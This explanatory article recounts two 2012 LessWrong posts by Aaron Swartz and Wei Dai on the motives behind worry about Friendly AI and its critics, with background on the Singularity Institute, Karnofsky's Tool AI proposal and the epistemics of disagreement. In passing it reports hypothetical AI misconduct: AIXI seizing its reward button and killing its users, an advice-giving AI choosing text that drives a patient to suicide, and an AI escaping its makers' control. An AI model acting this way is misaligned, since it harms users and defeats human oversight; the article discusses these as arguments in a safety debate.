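# The 2012 "cynical explanation" for why rationalists worry about Friendly AI: Aaron Swartz's post and Wei Dai's follow-up

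## Friendly AI and its critics on LessWrong up to mid-2012

*A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI* and *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* are two short posts that appeared in August 2012 on LessWrong, a website about human reasoning. Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and activist, wrote the first under the username aaronsw and asked what, apart from good arguments, might lead people to worry about artificial intelligence. Wei Dai, a regular on the site with a background in cryptography, wrote the second and asked the same question about those people's critics, including himself. FAI stands for Friendly AI, the term then used for both a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans and the project of building one.

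### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in November 2006. According to Ruben Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), the blog's theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, a new site where readers could also post and vote. The essays, known as the Sequences, became the community's common reading, and people who liked them came to call themselves rationalists.

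Yudkowsky's interest in AI long predates LessWrong. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to 1996. In 2000 he started SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and the technological transformation of humanity. He then co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, or SI), a small charity, to work on Friendly AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. According to the wiki history on the AI Alignment Forum, some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4. LessWrong users therefore cared about AI partly because Yudkowsky had recruited some of them from a list of people who already did.

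The overlap extended beyond one mailing list. Wei Dai had run another, on the philosophy of possible worlds, since 1998. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) remarked that two of the three authors whose papers he had cited in the list's founding message were now on the institute's advisory board. LessWrong also brought the institute attention and donors. By June 2010, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had received several requests for its opinion of the institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) was written by someone who then knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talks with the institute's president.

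### The argument for Friendly AI

Critics complained that the institute never set out its case clearly in one place, and two of the handiest summaries come from people who rejected it. One is by Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, and the other by Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In outline the case runs:

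1. People may well build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, perhaps within this century.
2. Such a machine will pursue whatever goals its design gives it, and people will not be able to stop it.
3. Most possible goals are bad for humans, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what could exist.
4. Someone therefore has to work out how to give a machine good goals before anyone builds one.

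Supporters usually pictured the AI's goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, with the AI acting to get the highest score it can. Many also expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that is good at programming improves its own design, the improved version does the same job faster, and soon nobody can catch up with it.

If this is right, it is dangerous to start with ordinary engineering. Engineers usually build a prototype, watch it fail and repair it, but they may get only one attempt at a machine that can outwit them. As Goertzel pointed out, anyone who fully accepts the argument should stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad abilities like a human's), stop publishing theory about how to build it, and look for a provably safe design. For this reason, the institute's own researchers did no practical AGI work.

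Yudkowsky gave an example of what they did instead in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had written equations for an ideal agent, AIXI, which acts to collect as much reward as possible. A specialist can see from the equations, without building anything, that the agent would try to seize control of the reward signal itself. Yudkowsky reported that Hutter came to agree, after some discussion, that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button. AIXI can't be built, because it needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how much this finding applies to machines that run on real hardware.

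### Objections to the argument

In the summer of 2010 a user from Germany posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* and got more than 500 comments. The user could follow much of the reasoning on the site but could not tell whether it had any outside support, and thought it looked like "a castle in the air". The user objected that no third party had checked the institute's probability estimates, and that people who surely knew the material, such as Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, did not seem nearly as alarmed as the institute.

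This complaint combines two ways of judging a claim, which LessWrong users called the inside view and the outside view. Someone who takes the inside view judges a claim by its own details, while someone who takes the outside view asks how similar claims, or the people who make them, have usually fared. For example, a builder estimating how long a renovation will take could add up the time for each job, which is the inside view, or look up how long the last ten renovations took, which is the outside view. Asking for the data behind the institute's estimates belongs to the inside view, and asking why Minsky is not worried is closer to the outside view. Swartz used both terms rather loosely in 2012.

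Yudkowsky answered in the comments, mostly by suggesting things to read. He pointed to his debate with Hanson about hard takeoff, and said that scientists gain no prestige from reviewing very long arguments by outsiders and that suspending judgement is "not a realistic policy". That last point is sound, but a reader who accepts it still needs some numbers, and the user had asked where the numbers came from.

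Another commenter's answer is more relevant to the question of motives. This donor, who had covered over 3 percent of the institute's operating costs that year, openly listed the reasons for giving. Some were arguments, such as that hardly any other organisation cared about the big picture. Others were more like wishes for a being that could explain the universe, rescue from death and pain, and a "tribe" with the same interests. The donor also thought that the institute would very probably fail.

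Goertzel's essay followed in October. He had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he was still one of the institute's advisers. He wrote the essay after the institute's sympathisers had filled his blog's comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief behind those comments, that whoever builds advanced AGI without a proof of safety, or something close to one, will very probably cause human extinction.

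Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but had seen no reason to think it likely. He found it fairly plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some feeling of connection with other creatures. Human values seemed robust to him, since they have kept changing and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical machine safe, because a proof holds only under assumptions about physics and about what "safe" means. He preferred to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers", game characters and household robots, study how they behave, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the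 results.

The disagreement between Goertzel and the institute depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. His programme is normal science if early systems stay weak for years, but it is exactly what the institute feared if one of them can escape its makers' control. Goertzel had a stake in the answer too, since the Scary Idea, if true, ruled out his own project.

Users discussed the point about empathy in the comments on a LessWrong post with the same title (2010). One insisted that a sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with humans because it would benefit from doing so. Another brought in comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. The reply was that the principle assumes a trader can only deal with the other party or ignore it, whereas an AI that could easily turn its trading partners into something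 more productive would gain more by doing that. This answers the economic argument well, but it assumes the AI has the power to do so. Relations still stayed cordial. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points on which Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, agreed.

Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, published the most thorough critique in May 2012. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute built an AI it believed Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the proof. To illustrate why, he quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who noted that cryptographers, after decades of work, still find errors in proofs of security and in the formal definitions of security. Dai thought Friendliness would be harder to prove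 and that researchers would not have decades to do it. Karnofsky thought Dai understated the danger, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

He also objected that the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked. Narrower AI tools might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He also put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant at over 90 percent. These figures are judgements, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first.

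### Tool AI

Karnofsky's remaining objection came with a proposal, which he had already discussed in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), an exchange with the institute's supporter Jaan Tallinn. He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would score best on a chosen measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, acts as a tool when it scores several routes and leaves the driver to choose. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software, including AGI, could run as a tool, and that people could use a tool AGI to study safety by experiment before running any agent. The institute had published practically nothing about this option, and in his view it was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

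In his mid-2012 reply, Yudkowsky examined Karnofsky's sketch of such a program, which would try every possible action, score each one and report the one with the highest score. No real planner can try everything. Even with a Rubik's cube, where a computer can work out the exact result of any series of moves, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves and another 15 to find a method that solves every position within 20. A machine that outdoes humans on open-ended problems would have to invent its own methods, and its answers would depend on those methods as well as on the measure its programmers chose.

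Displaying the answer is not simple either. If the machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify the claim by hand. Programmers might then require answers that users can understand, but Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The machine only displays text, but it chooses that text for its effect on the reader.

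Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by giving advice. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and trading programs place orders without a human approving each one. Minsky, Kurzweil and the other well-known thinkers on the subject had not proposed Tool AI as the obvious solution, so he did not think the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He concluded that choosing the safest design would require the same Friendly AI specialists, whichever design that turned out to be.

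Yudkowsky was persuasive about the hidden difficulties of tools but less so about how they compare with agents. Karnofsky had called tools dangerous too, but much less so than agents. How much less depends on what people gain by having a human approve the machine's suggestions, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had not made much progress on defining that gain precisely.

### Objections to the people

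Many critics also had opinions of Yudkowsky or his colleagues, though none of these views required one. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), written by a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that hearing of Yudkowsky had put people off the cause. The student knew many clever people who might otherwise have taken the risk of human extinction seriously, and blamed remarks such as one in which Yudkowsky imagined his own death by meteorite and said that a colleague would have the job of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky". In the student's account, people took this for a bid for status, and their dislike of Yudkowsky spread to the cause. The student thought that donations to the institute were, for the time being, doing harm, and that the effect was the same whether or not Yudkowsky's claims were true.

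Status was therefore part of the discussion two years before Swartz's post. The student quoted another LessWrong writer, Yvain, who had suggested that some people hold unpopular beliefs because it makes them feel important, like a conspiracy theorist who has seen through a secret that everyone else missed. But the student was describing how Yudkowsky looked to others, and attributed his remarks to social naivety. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture and no longer applied. This kind of criticism could settle little. In the comments, two users applied the same published checklist of the signs of a cult to LessWrong, and one found it a likely case while the other decided that it probably was not a cult.

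Karnofsky assessed the institute's staff in a separate part of his critique. He found few impressive endorsements and few achievements that outsiders could measure. He also saw no good evidence for staff and supporters' belief in their own superior rationality, which he attributed to wishful thinking, and he raised a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, largely agreed with the criticism of the institute's past competence and accepted that it had not answered the other complaints in clear writing. These were reasonable concerns for a charity evaluator to raise, because donors who cannot evaluate the mathematics have to rely on their judgment of the staff. But they have little to do with whether advanced AI is dangerous, and Karnofsky called reducing the risk of extinction a fairly promising cause even though he declined to recommend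 the institute.

### The two authors

Wei Dai took the prospect of superintelligent machines seriously but doubted the institute's plan for dealing with it. He preferred work on raising human intelligence or on uploading (copying human minds onto computers). He had earlier been enthusiastic about the cypherpunk movement, whose members hoped to protect personal freedom with cryptography, but gave up on it after inventing some of the key technology and seeing in detail how it would have to work.

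Swartz came to the subject as a GiveWell volunteer. GiveWell's staff wrote to him in May 2011 because they enjoyed his blog, and he began helping with technical problems and commenting on the research. The friend who wrote GiveWell's memorial after his death in January 2013 listed self-scepticism among Swartz's interests. LessWrong users identified aaronsw as Swartz in the comments on another of his critical posts. They also discussed his prosecution for downloading articles from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and one warned that exploits of that kind could ruin any small charity associated with them.

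## Aaron Swartz's post and the replies to it

Swartz posted the five-paragraph "A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI" on 4 August 2012. It drew a lot of discussion but a relatively low score. On GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong, it has 28 points from reader votes and 172 comments. Swartz's post on which biases are most worth overcoming, published less than three hours later, has 103 points and 70 comments. Only five of the fifty highest-scoring posts that month drew more comments than "A cynical explanation".

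### The post

A friend who had heard Swartz's stories about LessWrong asked whether it was a coincidence that so many of its users cared about Friendly AI. The friend also asked whether they would all be working to save the world from asteroids if that had been Yudkowsky's obsession. Swartz allowed that rational thought might simply lead people to Friendly AI, which he called the inside view. On what he called the outside view, he thought the cause especially attracted "armchair rationalists" because it let them do something heroic "without ever confronting reality".

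He explained this by comparing the two dangers. Stopping an asteroid requires building things, testing them and solving many engineering problems, but people can save the planet from AI, he wrote, without getting out of bed. He also took the debate about Tool AI, which Karnofsky had started in May, as a sign that the institute's supporters had withdrawn even further from reality. Plenty of AI researchers spent their days building models and analysing data, but the institute's view, as Swartz described it, was that nobody should begin to implement an AI until someone had solved all the theoretical problems. He found this convenient for people who preferred theory.

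Swartz conceded at the end of his post that none of this proved that working on Friendly AI was irrational. But it seemed "awfully suspicious" to him that people who enjoy thinking about ideas had persuaded themselves that they could save the species by doing so.

Swartz's explanation differed from his friend's. The friend suspected that users had picked up the worry from Yudkowsky, the site's founder, and would have worried about asteroids if he had written about those instead. Swartz suspected that users had settled on a danger they could fight by doing what they already enjoyed, which would rule out asteroids however much Yudkowsky wrote about them. Swartz did not mention this conflict. The two explanations can be combined if Yudkowsky supplied the topic and convenience affected which of his readers stayed, but that is a weaker claim than either.

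### Founder influence

Several replies discussed how AI had become the site's topic. One commenter complained that Swartz had imagined people lazily looking for a cause that required only ideas, which made no sense historically, and that he had confused LessWrong with the Singularity Institute. The history supports this complaint, because AI was Yudkowsky's subject long before LessWrong opened, and nobody on the site chose it by looking for a danger to worry about. The convenience of such a cause could still have influenced who joined and who kept reading.

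Another commenter thought there was little left to explain, because the founder was deeply interested in both rationality and AI, so people who came for one heard a lot about the other. If such people are also more likely than average to find AI interesting, many will end up caring about it even if none of them are deceiving themselves. This explains the coincidence that puzzled the friend, whether or not the institute's arguments are right.

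One user said they would not have listened to Yudkowsky if he had not been talking about AI, and guessed that others had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his popular fan fiction. This complicates the friend's question, because a LessWrong about asteroids would have had partly different readers, and it is hard to know what they would have believed.

Another commenter drew a sarcastic parallel with physics. In the site's 2011 survey, 56.5 percent of respondents agreed with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. The commenter wanted the next survey to ask how many of them could solve the Schrödinger equation for a hydrogen atom. A reply noted that one poll of cosmologists and physicists had found almost exactly the same level of support. So if users were deferring to Yudkowsky about physics, his view was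 at least common among the experts polled. But several of the best-known people in AI did not seem to share his alarm about it.

### Convenience

The most effective reply to the convenience explanation was a parody about asteroids. Taking the outside view, its writer argued that saving the planet from AI required people to learn all sorts of things, prove theorems and solve difficult problems in philosophy, whereas engineers and astronomers could save it from asteroids without leaving their own fields. The asteroid threat also justified NASA's budget and more money for nuclear weapons, which would be needed to blow up an asteroid. The writer added that this seemed suspicious, though it did not prove that anti-asteroid programmes were self-interested waste.

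The exchange continued with the argument that this kind of cynicism "proves everything, and so proves nothing", because every plan benefits some group. Only people who warned of a danger and did nothing about it could escape suspicion, and they would be even less credible because they would not seem to believe their own warning.

The answer to this is presumably Swartz's own, since it refers to "my suspicion". He explained that he was suspicious because the institute's strategy had no drawbacks for its supporters, not because it had some benefits for them. An asteroid plan that used NASA and nuclear weapons would not surprise him, but he would be surprised if the plan did not require anyone to do anything particularly hard. He said the institute's goals kept turning out to be things its people would enjoy anyway, such as writing blog posts to promote their ideas, rather than difficult things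 "at which they might conspicuously fail".

This argument is better than the one in the post, and the parody does not refute it. It also includes the factual claim that the strategy was easy for the people who adopted it and required little sacrifice. People denied this in many of the other replies.

Some commenters insisted that the work was hard. One invited Swartz to produce the stay-in-bed version of a problem that worried the institute's supporters, which was how an AI could prove that a change to its own program would not make it behave in unexpected and possibly fatal ways. The commenter mentioned Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relies on such a system therefore has trouble showing that a successor that reasons in the same way can be trusted. The problem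 is difficult, but people who like mathematics often enjoy difficult problems. Swartz had asked for something at which they might visibly fail, and a theorist who has not solved a problem by the end of the year can always say that it needs more time.

Another commenter asked what Swartz thought of theoretical physics, which also consists largely of arguments. The reply was that some of it eventually leads to experiments, such as those that had recently discovered the Higgs boson. The institute had nothing comparable, and the closest it came was Yudkowsky's argument about AIXI, which Hutter had come to accept. According to one commenter, researchers outside the institute had produced the first formal proofs related to that argument, for a 2011 conference, and nobody had proved what a real machine of this kind would do. So experts could check at least some of the theory and be persuaded by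 it, even though there was no machine to test.

Other commenters distinguished worrying about a danger from working on it. Many people worry about asteroids without building rockets or claiming to. One user pointed out that for most people, supporting either cause means earning money and giving some of it away. Another doubted that many users believed chatting on LessWrong helped prevent a catastrophe. If so, the convenience explanation applies to far fewer people than Swartz suggested, because someone who worries but does nothing gets no heroic role from it.

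People who knew the community offline also replied. A user who had lived in San Francisco described people who were always running experiments on themselves and who demanded concrete examples and predictions. Another said that users in the New York area were busy doing things, and that this seemed unrelated to how much they worried about AI. This user was a donor, though, and admitted some concern about whether the institute would produce research that outsiders could verify. These are anecdotes about friends, so they are weak evidence either way.

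An employee of the institute said they would have been much happier without having to worry about Friendly AI. They did not think the work had a very high chance of saving the world, and they had become interested in the subject long before the institute offered them a badly needed income. Nobody can check a statement like this, and people are poor judges of their own motives. Still, the employee described the worry as a burden, and the belief behind it was even more inconvenient for programmers who hoped to build AGI.

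One commenter attacked Swartz's use of the term "outside view". Someone who takes the outside view of asteroids looks up how often large ones hit the Earth and finds that the risk is very low. Swartz had not looked up any such frequency. To take the outside view of his own suspicion, he would have needed a list of causes that suited their supporters' tastes and some record of how many turned out to be mistaken, but he had only one case.

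### Other cynical explanations

Other commenters also offered cynical explanations but proposed different motives. One thought signalling made more sense. In this view, people who express concern about moral issues show others how caring they are, and they appear more caring the more remote the object of their concern. Worrying about AI would then raise a person's status in the same way as worrying about whales or distant descendants.

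An objector replied that helping puppies or soup kitchens would win far more respect from neighbours and colleagues than worrying about a "robot apocalypse". The defenders then narrowed the explanation to respect within a small group such as LessWrong, where helping puppies would earn little. One argued that humans evolved in tribes of about a hundred people at most and will work much too hard for status in a group of that size, whether or not it makes sense to outsiders.

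This version is too general because it fits any group and any topic. Another user observed that worrying about X always impresses people who care about X, which doesn't explain why X was AI. The same user's best guess was that Yudkowsky had the highest status on the site and worried about AI, and that other respected members had since joined him. This is the founder influence explanation again, with status as the reason people follow the founder. It also doesn't explain why anyone would want the respect of LessWrong when the internet had many larger communities. One answer was that the internet has room for many small groups, and that other apocalyptic movements find followers without being prominent.

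One commenter suggested instead that Friendly AI gave people a goal to organise their lives around that was not "already in the hands of professionals". Someone who wants a large purpose can establish themselves fairly easily in a new field, whereas medicine or climate science would require years of training first. The commenter did not know whether this was fair. Unlike the status explanation, the suggestion offers a reason why the topic was AI and not asteroids, which astronomers and space agencies already studied. It also fits Swartz's observation about armchairs without assuming that anyone was lazy. But a careful altruist without this motive might also choose Friendly AI, because one more person is likely to make the most difference in a new field.

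Commenters briefly suggested two more motives. One thought that very intelligent people may be lonely and want someone cleverer to talk to. Another quoted a scene from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* in which a computer tells two philosophers that its long calculation will bring them endless publicity as long as they keep disagreeing. It is not clear why anyone should prefer Swartz's explanation when there are so many others, all easy to invent and none tested.

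### Swartz as a critic

One long comment classed Swartz among the institute's "unconstructive" critics, though its writer thought him capable of more. Swartz had by then published three posts criticising the institute or Yudkowsky for not being fully rational, and the commenter objected that none of them simply said what the institute was doing wrong. In the commenter's view, the cynical post gave a motive for a supposed mistake without showing that it was one, while the other two gave general advice about rationality and used the institute or Yudkowsky as the main example of what to avoid.

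The argument grew more heated in the replies to *Self-skepticism*, which Swartz posted on 6 August. Its main idea was the physicist Richard Feynman's view that scientists must go to great lengths to prove themselves wrong because they so easily fool themselves. In the original version, Swartz cited the institute's list of frequently asked questions as an example of failing to do this, because he thought it dismissed doubts about the Singularity in a single cursory paragraph. A user called wedrifid accused him of starting from a wish to associate the institute with self-delusion and then presenting it as a general lesson. Another user found wedrifid's tone excessive but agreed that Swartz had obviously fitted the lesson to the example. A more sympathetic reader pictured a GiveWell fan who had found the institute's answers weak and wanted to know whether he was missing something.

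Swartz replied that he would love an example that did not provoke this reaction, thought of one on the train, and rewrote the post. The revised version compares two other organisations. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, combined 31 studies of whether support from hospital nurses helps people stop smoking, checked for several kinds of bias, and cautiously reported a modest effect. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended a plan to change Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and called its opponents' arguments weak and flawed. The early comments now respond to text that is no longer in the post, and a later reader asked whether someone had edited it.

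A user called Randaly conceded that the institute's arguments did not meet the standard of GiveWell's analyses, but doubted that they could, since they concerned an abrupt future change and not the results of past actions. Another user, commenting on *Self-skepticism*, pointed out that the institute had nearly reversed its mission, from bringing about the Singularity as quickly as possible to delaying it until people could make it go well. This shows that the institute had some ability to change its mind. It does not count much against the convenience explanation, however, because the change gave theory a larger place in the institute's plans.

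### When a motive counts against a belief

Swartz conceded that his suspicion proved nothing, but he did not say how much weight it should have. That depends on whether readers take the worry seriously because many intelligent people share it or because they have examined the arguments themselves.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much an endorsement helps readers who rely on other people's opinions. Suppose that ten of a hundred proposed causes are worthwhile. People who love ideas look at all of them, and endorse each worthwhile cause with probability 0.8 and each worthless one with probability 0.4. On average, they will endorse 8 of the ten worthwhile causes and 36 of the ninety worthless ones. Their endorsement therefore raises the chance that a cause is worthwhile from 10 percent to about 18 percent (8 in 44).

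Now suppose that Swartz is right, and that these people endorse any cause they can work on by thinking, with probability 0.8 whether or not it is worthwhile. They will endorse the same 8 worthwhile causes but 72 worthless ones. The chance that an endorsed cause is worthwhile is then 8 in 80, or 10 percent, which is the starting figure. A reader who had gone up to 18 percent because so many clever people were worried should go back to 10 percent. That reader has only lost some evidence for the cause, although it can feel like finding evidence against it. The figure would fall below 10 percent only if people who love ideas endorsed worthless causes more often than worthwhile ones, and their taste for thinking is no reason to expect that.

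Readers who have examined the arguments can judge them without considering the motives of the people who make them. In the essay "Bulverism" (1941), C. S. Lewis criticized people who assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. His example was a man who believes, after doing his accounts, that he has a large balance at the bank. Studying the man's psychology will not reveal whether this is wishful thinking. Somebody has to check the sums, and if they are right, the man's wishes do not matter. Likewise, if the institute's argument about machine goals is sound, it remains sound even if the person making it enjoys doing so.

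Philosophers have since asked whether Lewis's rule has exceptions. People's doubts about their own thinking can be good reasons to change their minds about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of Descartes, who convinced himself that he might be dreaming and so stopped being sure that he had hands. A popular case is closer to the friend's question about asteroids. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction in the theory of meaning that those who had studied at Harvard rejected. He had studied at Oxford, and suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

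Roger White, in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), doubted that discoveries of this kind undermine a belief much by themselves. People in Cohen's position are troubled largely because equally able philosophers disagree with them, which would be a problem however each side formed its opinion. Katia Vavova, in "Irrelevant Influences" (2018), proposed that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Learning that a teacher or a founder influenced them only sometimes provides such a reason. By this standard, LessWrong users who learned that they got their worry from Yudkowsky would also need some reason to think him unreliable about AI before revising it.

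The convenience explanation is stronger when the same motive also determined which arguments people produced and heard. Suppose a thorough and impartial search would find ten independent considerations, five for a cause and five against. Each one in favour doubles the odds that the cause is worthwhile, and each one against halves them. Somebody who starts at 10 percent and hears all ten will end at 10 percent. But if the people with the time and interest to search want the cause to be worthwhile, they may find all five considerations in favour and only two against. Their audience will then multiply the odds by eight and arrive at 47 percent. Every argument the audience heard may be good, and Lewis's remedy of checking the sums will not reveal the problem, because the sums leave out the three arguments they never heard.

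How far this happened at LessWrong is hard to say. Users there did welcome some objections. Randaly mentioned that Karnofsky's critique was then the most upvoted post in the site's history, and wedrifid even thought that Swartz's criticism got more votes than it deserved because some readers liked to reward contrarians. But users could only upvote objections that somebody had written down, and the specialists best able to find new ones had little reason to spend months on a small charity's theory. People who built AI for a living did have a motive to look for flaws in the theory, since it implied that they should stop, so it made sense to look for the missing objections among theirs. Their interests would also have filtered the arguments, but in the opposite direction.

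## Wei Dai's follow-up about the critics

Wei Dai posted *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* on 13 August 2012, nine days after Swartz's post, and linked to Swartz's at the top. It drew 49 comments, far fewer than Swartz's, but a slightly higher score of 31 points. Dai was one of the critics himself. He had noticed that many people objected to the Singularity Institute's plan to form a team and build a Friendly AI, but that few of them agreed on what anyone should do instead. He listed seven suggestions:

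- work on computer security
- improve laws and institutions
- work on uploading
- raise human intelligence
- build AI that does not act on its own, such as Tool AI, an "Oracle" that only answers questions, or software for formal reasoning
- pursue mainstream academic approaches to AGI, or leave the matter to the academics already working on them
- forget about the Singularity and turn to more ordinary goals.

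Dai argued that ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree, so most if not all of these suggestions probably came from people who were being less than rational. He started with his own suggestions, uploading and raising human intelligence. He noticed that he tended to be too optimistic about a technology at first and to grow more pessimistic as he learned the details. As a result, he had the highest hopes for the technologies he knew least about. His enthusiasm for the cypherpunks had faded in the same way.

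Wei Dai left it to the reader to explain the other critics, because he did not want to offend them. He concluded that he could not trust any of the critics, himself included, and he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better at working out how to face the Singularity. He did not know what useful lesson to draw from this, so he asked LessWrong.

Despite the title, Dai's account of himself is hardly cynical. Swartz suspected people of believing what suited them, but Dai described an error of judgment unrelated to status and with no obvious benefit to him. Such an error is also easier to check for than a motive, because he could study uploading in detail and see whether he was still hopeful. Tool AI may be another example, since Karnofsky's version looked simple until Yudkowsky listed the problems its programmers would have to solve. But this bias only makes unfamiliar plans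 look too good, so Friendly AI is no easier even if all seven alternatives are harder than their supporters think.

### Should rational people agree?

The usual basis for Dai's premise is a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior), then receive different information and update on it correctly. If their new estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

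For example, suppose two people both give a plan a 50 percent chance of working. Each then privately runs an independent test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. One gets a good result and goes up to 80 percent, while the other gets a bad result and goes down to 20 percent. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, and both return to 50 percent.

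The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. The first person's estimate must be the same in all of them, whatever that person has privately seen, or it would not be common knowledge. The average over these situations therefore equals the first person's estimate. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's estimate. Since both people started with the same prior, they are averaging the same thing, and their estimates cannot differ.

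Real critics do not meet these conditions, as several commenters pointed out. One argued that agreement requires shareable evidence and close enough priors, and that the Sequences offered too little evidence about superhuman AI on reasonable hardware to overcome a difference in priors. Aumann's theorem does not require people to know each other's evidence, only each other's estimates. But the objection about priors is correct, and the theorem does not specify which prior to start with.

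The theorem is also about what is true, while Dai's list was about what to do. One commenter imagined two people, one who values paper clips and one who values thumbtacks. Both could be perfectly rational and still disagree about what they should do. The suggestions on Dai's list are compatible too, since someone can support both better laws and better computer security, and two critics with different favourites may each think the other's is a good idea.

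Another commenter denied that the critics disagreed at all. The commenter argued that if someone claims X is the largest member of a set, several people can each name a different larger member and still agree that X is not the largest. Dai replied with examples of direct conflict. Nick Szabo, a fellow critic of the institute, recommended computer security and thought uploading was a waste of time. Dai had argued that security work was of little use, and David Dalrymple, who had also criticised Friendly AI, was working on uploading. The commenter then argued that most critics would still find even the far-fetched alternatives more achievable than Friendly AI.

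Dai's examples show that some critics were wrong, unless they wanted different things. Szabo and Dalrymple could hardly both be right about uploading. But people can be wrong because they have little time or information, and saying that someone falls short of an ideal reasoner is a weak criticism. The same commenter also noticed that the sample had a gap, because people who thought the subject was nonsense seldom bothered to criticise the institute in detail. Hanson had done so because he took the subject seriously.

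### Ten thousand research topics

One commenter used a simple model to argue that critics can disagree about the best plan and still be right to reject a bad one. In the model, only one of 10,000 possible research topics is right, and three critics each draw up a shortlist of ten. Each shortlist contains the right topic and nine random others, and each critic picks a favourite at random from their own list.

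Together the critics list at most 28 topics: the right one and three sets of nine wrong ones. Any particular wrong topic has less than a 0.3 percent chance of being listed, so the critics will almost always agree in rejecting it. But each critic has only a one in ten chance of choosing the right topic as a favourite, so all three choose it only once in 1,000 cases (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Each critic has done extremely well to narrow 10,000 topics to ten, but anyone who asked for their favourites would think they were hopelessly confused.

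The commenter assumed the critics were skilled, so the model cannot show that the institute's real critics were. But the real critics could try comparing whole shortlists. In the model, any two lists share the right topic, and the chance that they also share a wrong one is below 1 percent.

Dai replied that he had never meant to suggest that the critics' disagreement vindicated Friendly AI. He worried that people's answers were "so noisy as to be virtually useless", and he wanted to know whether anyone could extract something useful from them. He doubted that averaging would help, because he thought systematic biases probably caused much of the noise. If a hundred people guess a weight and each is typically wrong by 50 kilograms in a random direction, their average will typically be wrong by only about 5, but if they all guess 50 kilograms too high, the average will be too high by the same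 amount. He also didn't see how to subtract the biases, since whoever tried would probably have biases of their own that were large compared with the signal they were looking for.

Shared biases would also spoil the comparison of shortlists. Suppose the three critics have read the same books and choose their nine wrong topics from the same 20 fashionable ones. On average, nearly two wrong topics will then appear on all three lists alongside the right one (20 × 0.45³ ≈ 1.8). The critics will also all reject every unfashionable wrong topic, but only because it is unfashionable. They could reject the right topic for the same reason if it had no guaranteed place on the lists.

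Dai's other point was that people disagreed about whether a given approach would do good, do harm or make no difference. In the model, a rich donor could safely fund all 28 topics to be certain of including the right one, because the wrong ones only waste money. That is not safe if some of the wrong ones make a catastrophe more likely, as the institute believed ordinary AGI research did. Dai therefore rejected the idea of raising enough money to fund the most popular approaches.

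Some commenters tried to find common ground. One doubted that Friendly AI would work but was glad somebody was trying, and wanted LessWrong to be a clearinghouse for other ideas too. Another proposed studying the risks first and deciding what to build afterwards, with separate organisations to build AI and to judge its safety. This proposal would have suited many of the critics, but it gave no way to decide when the risks had been studied enough.

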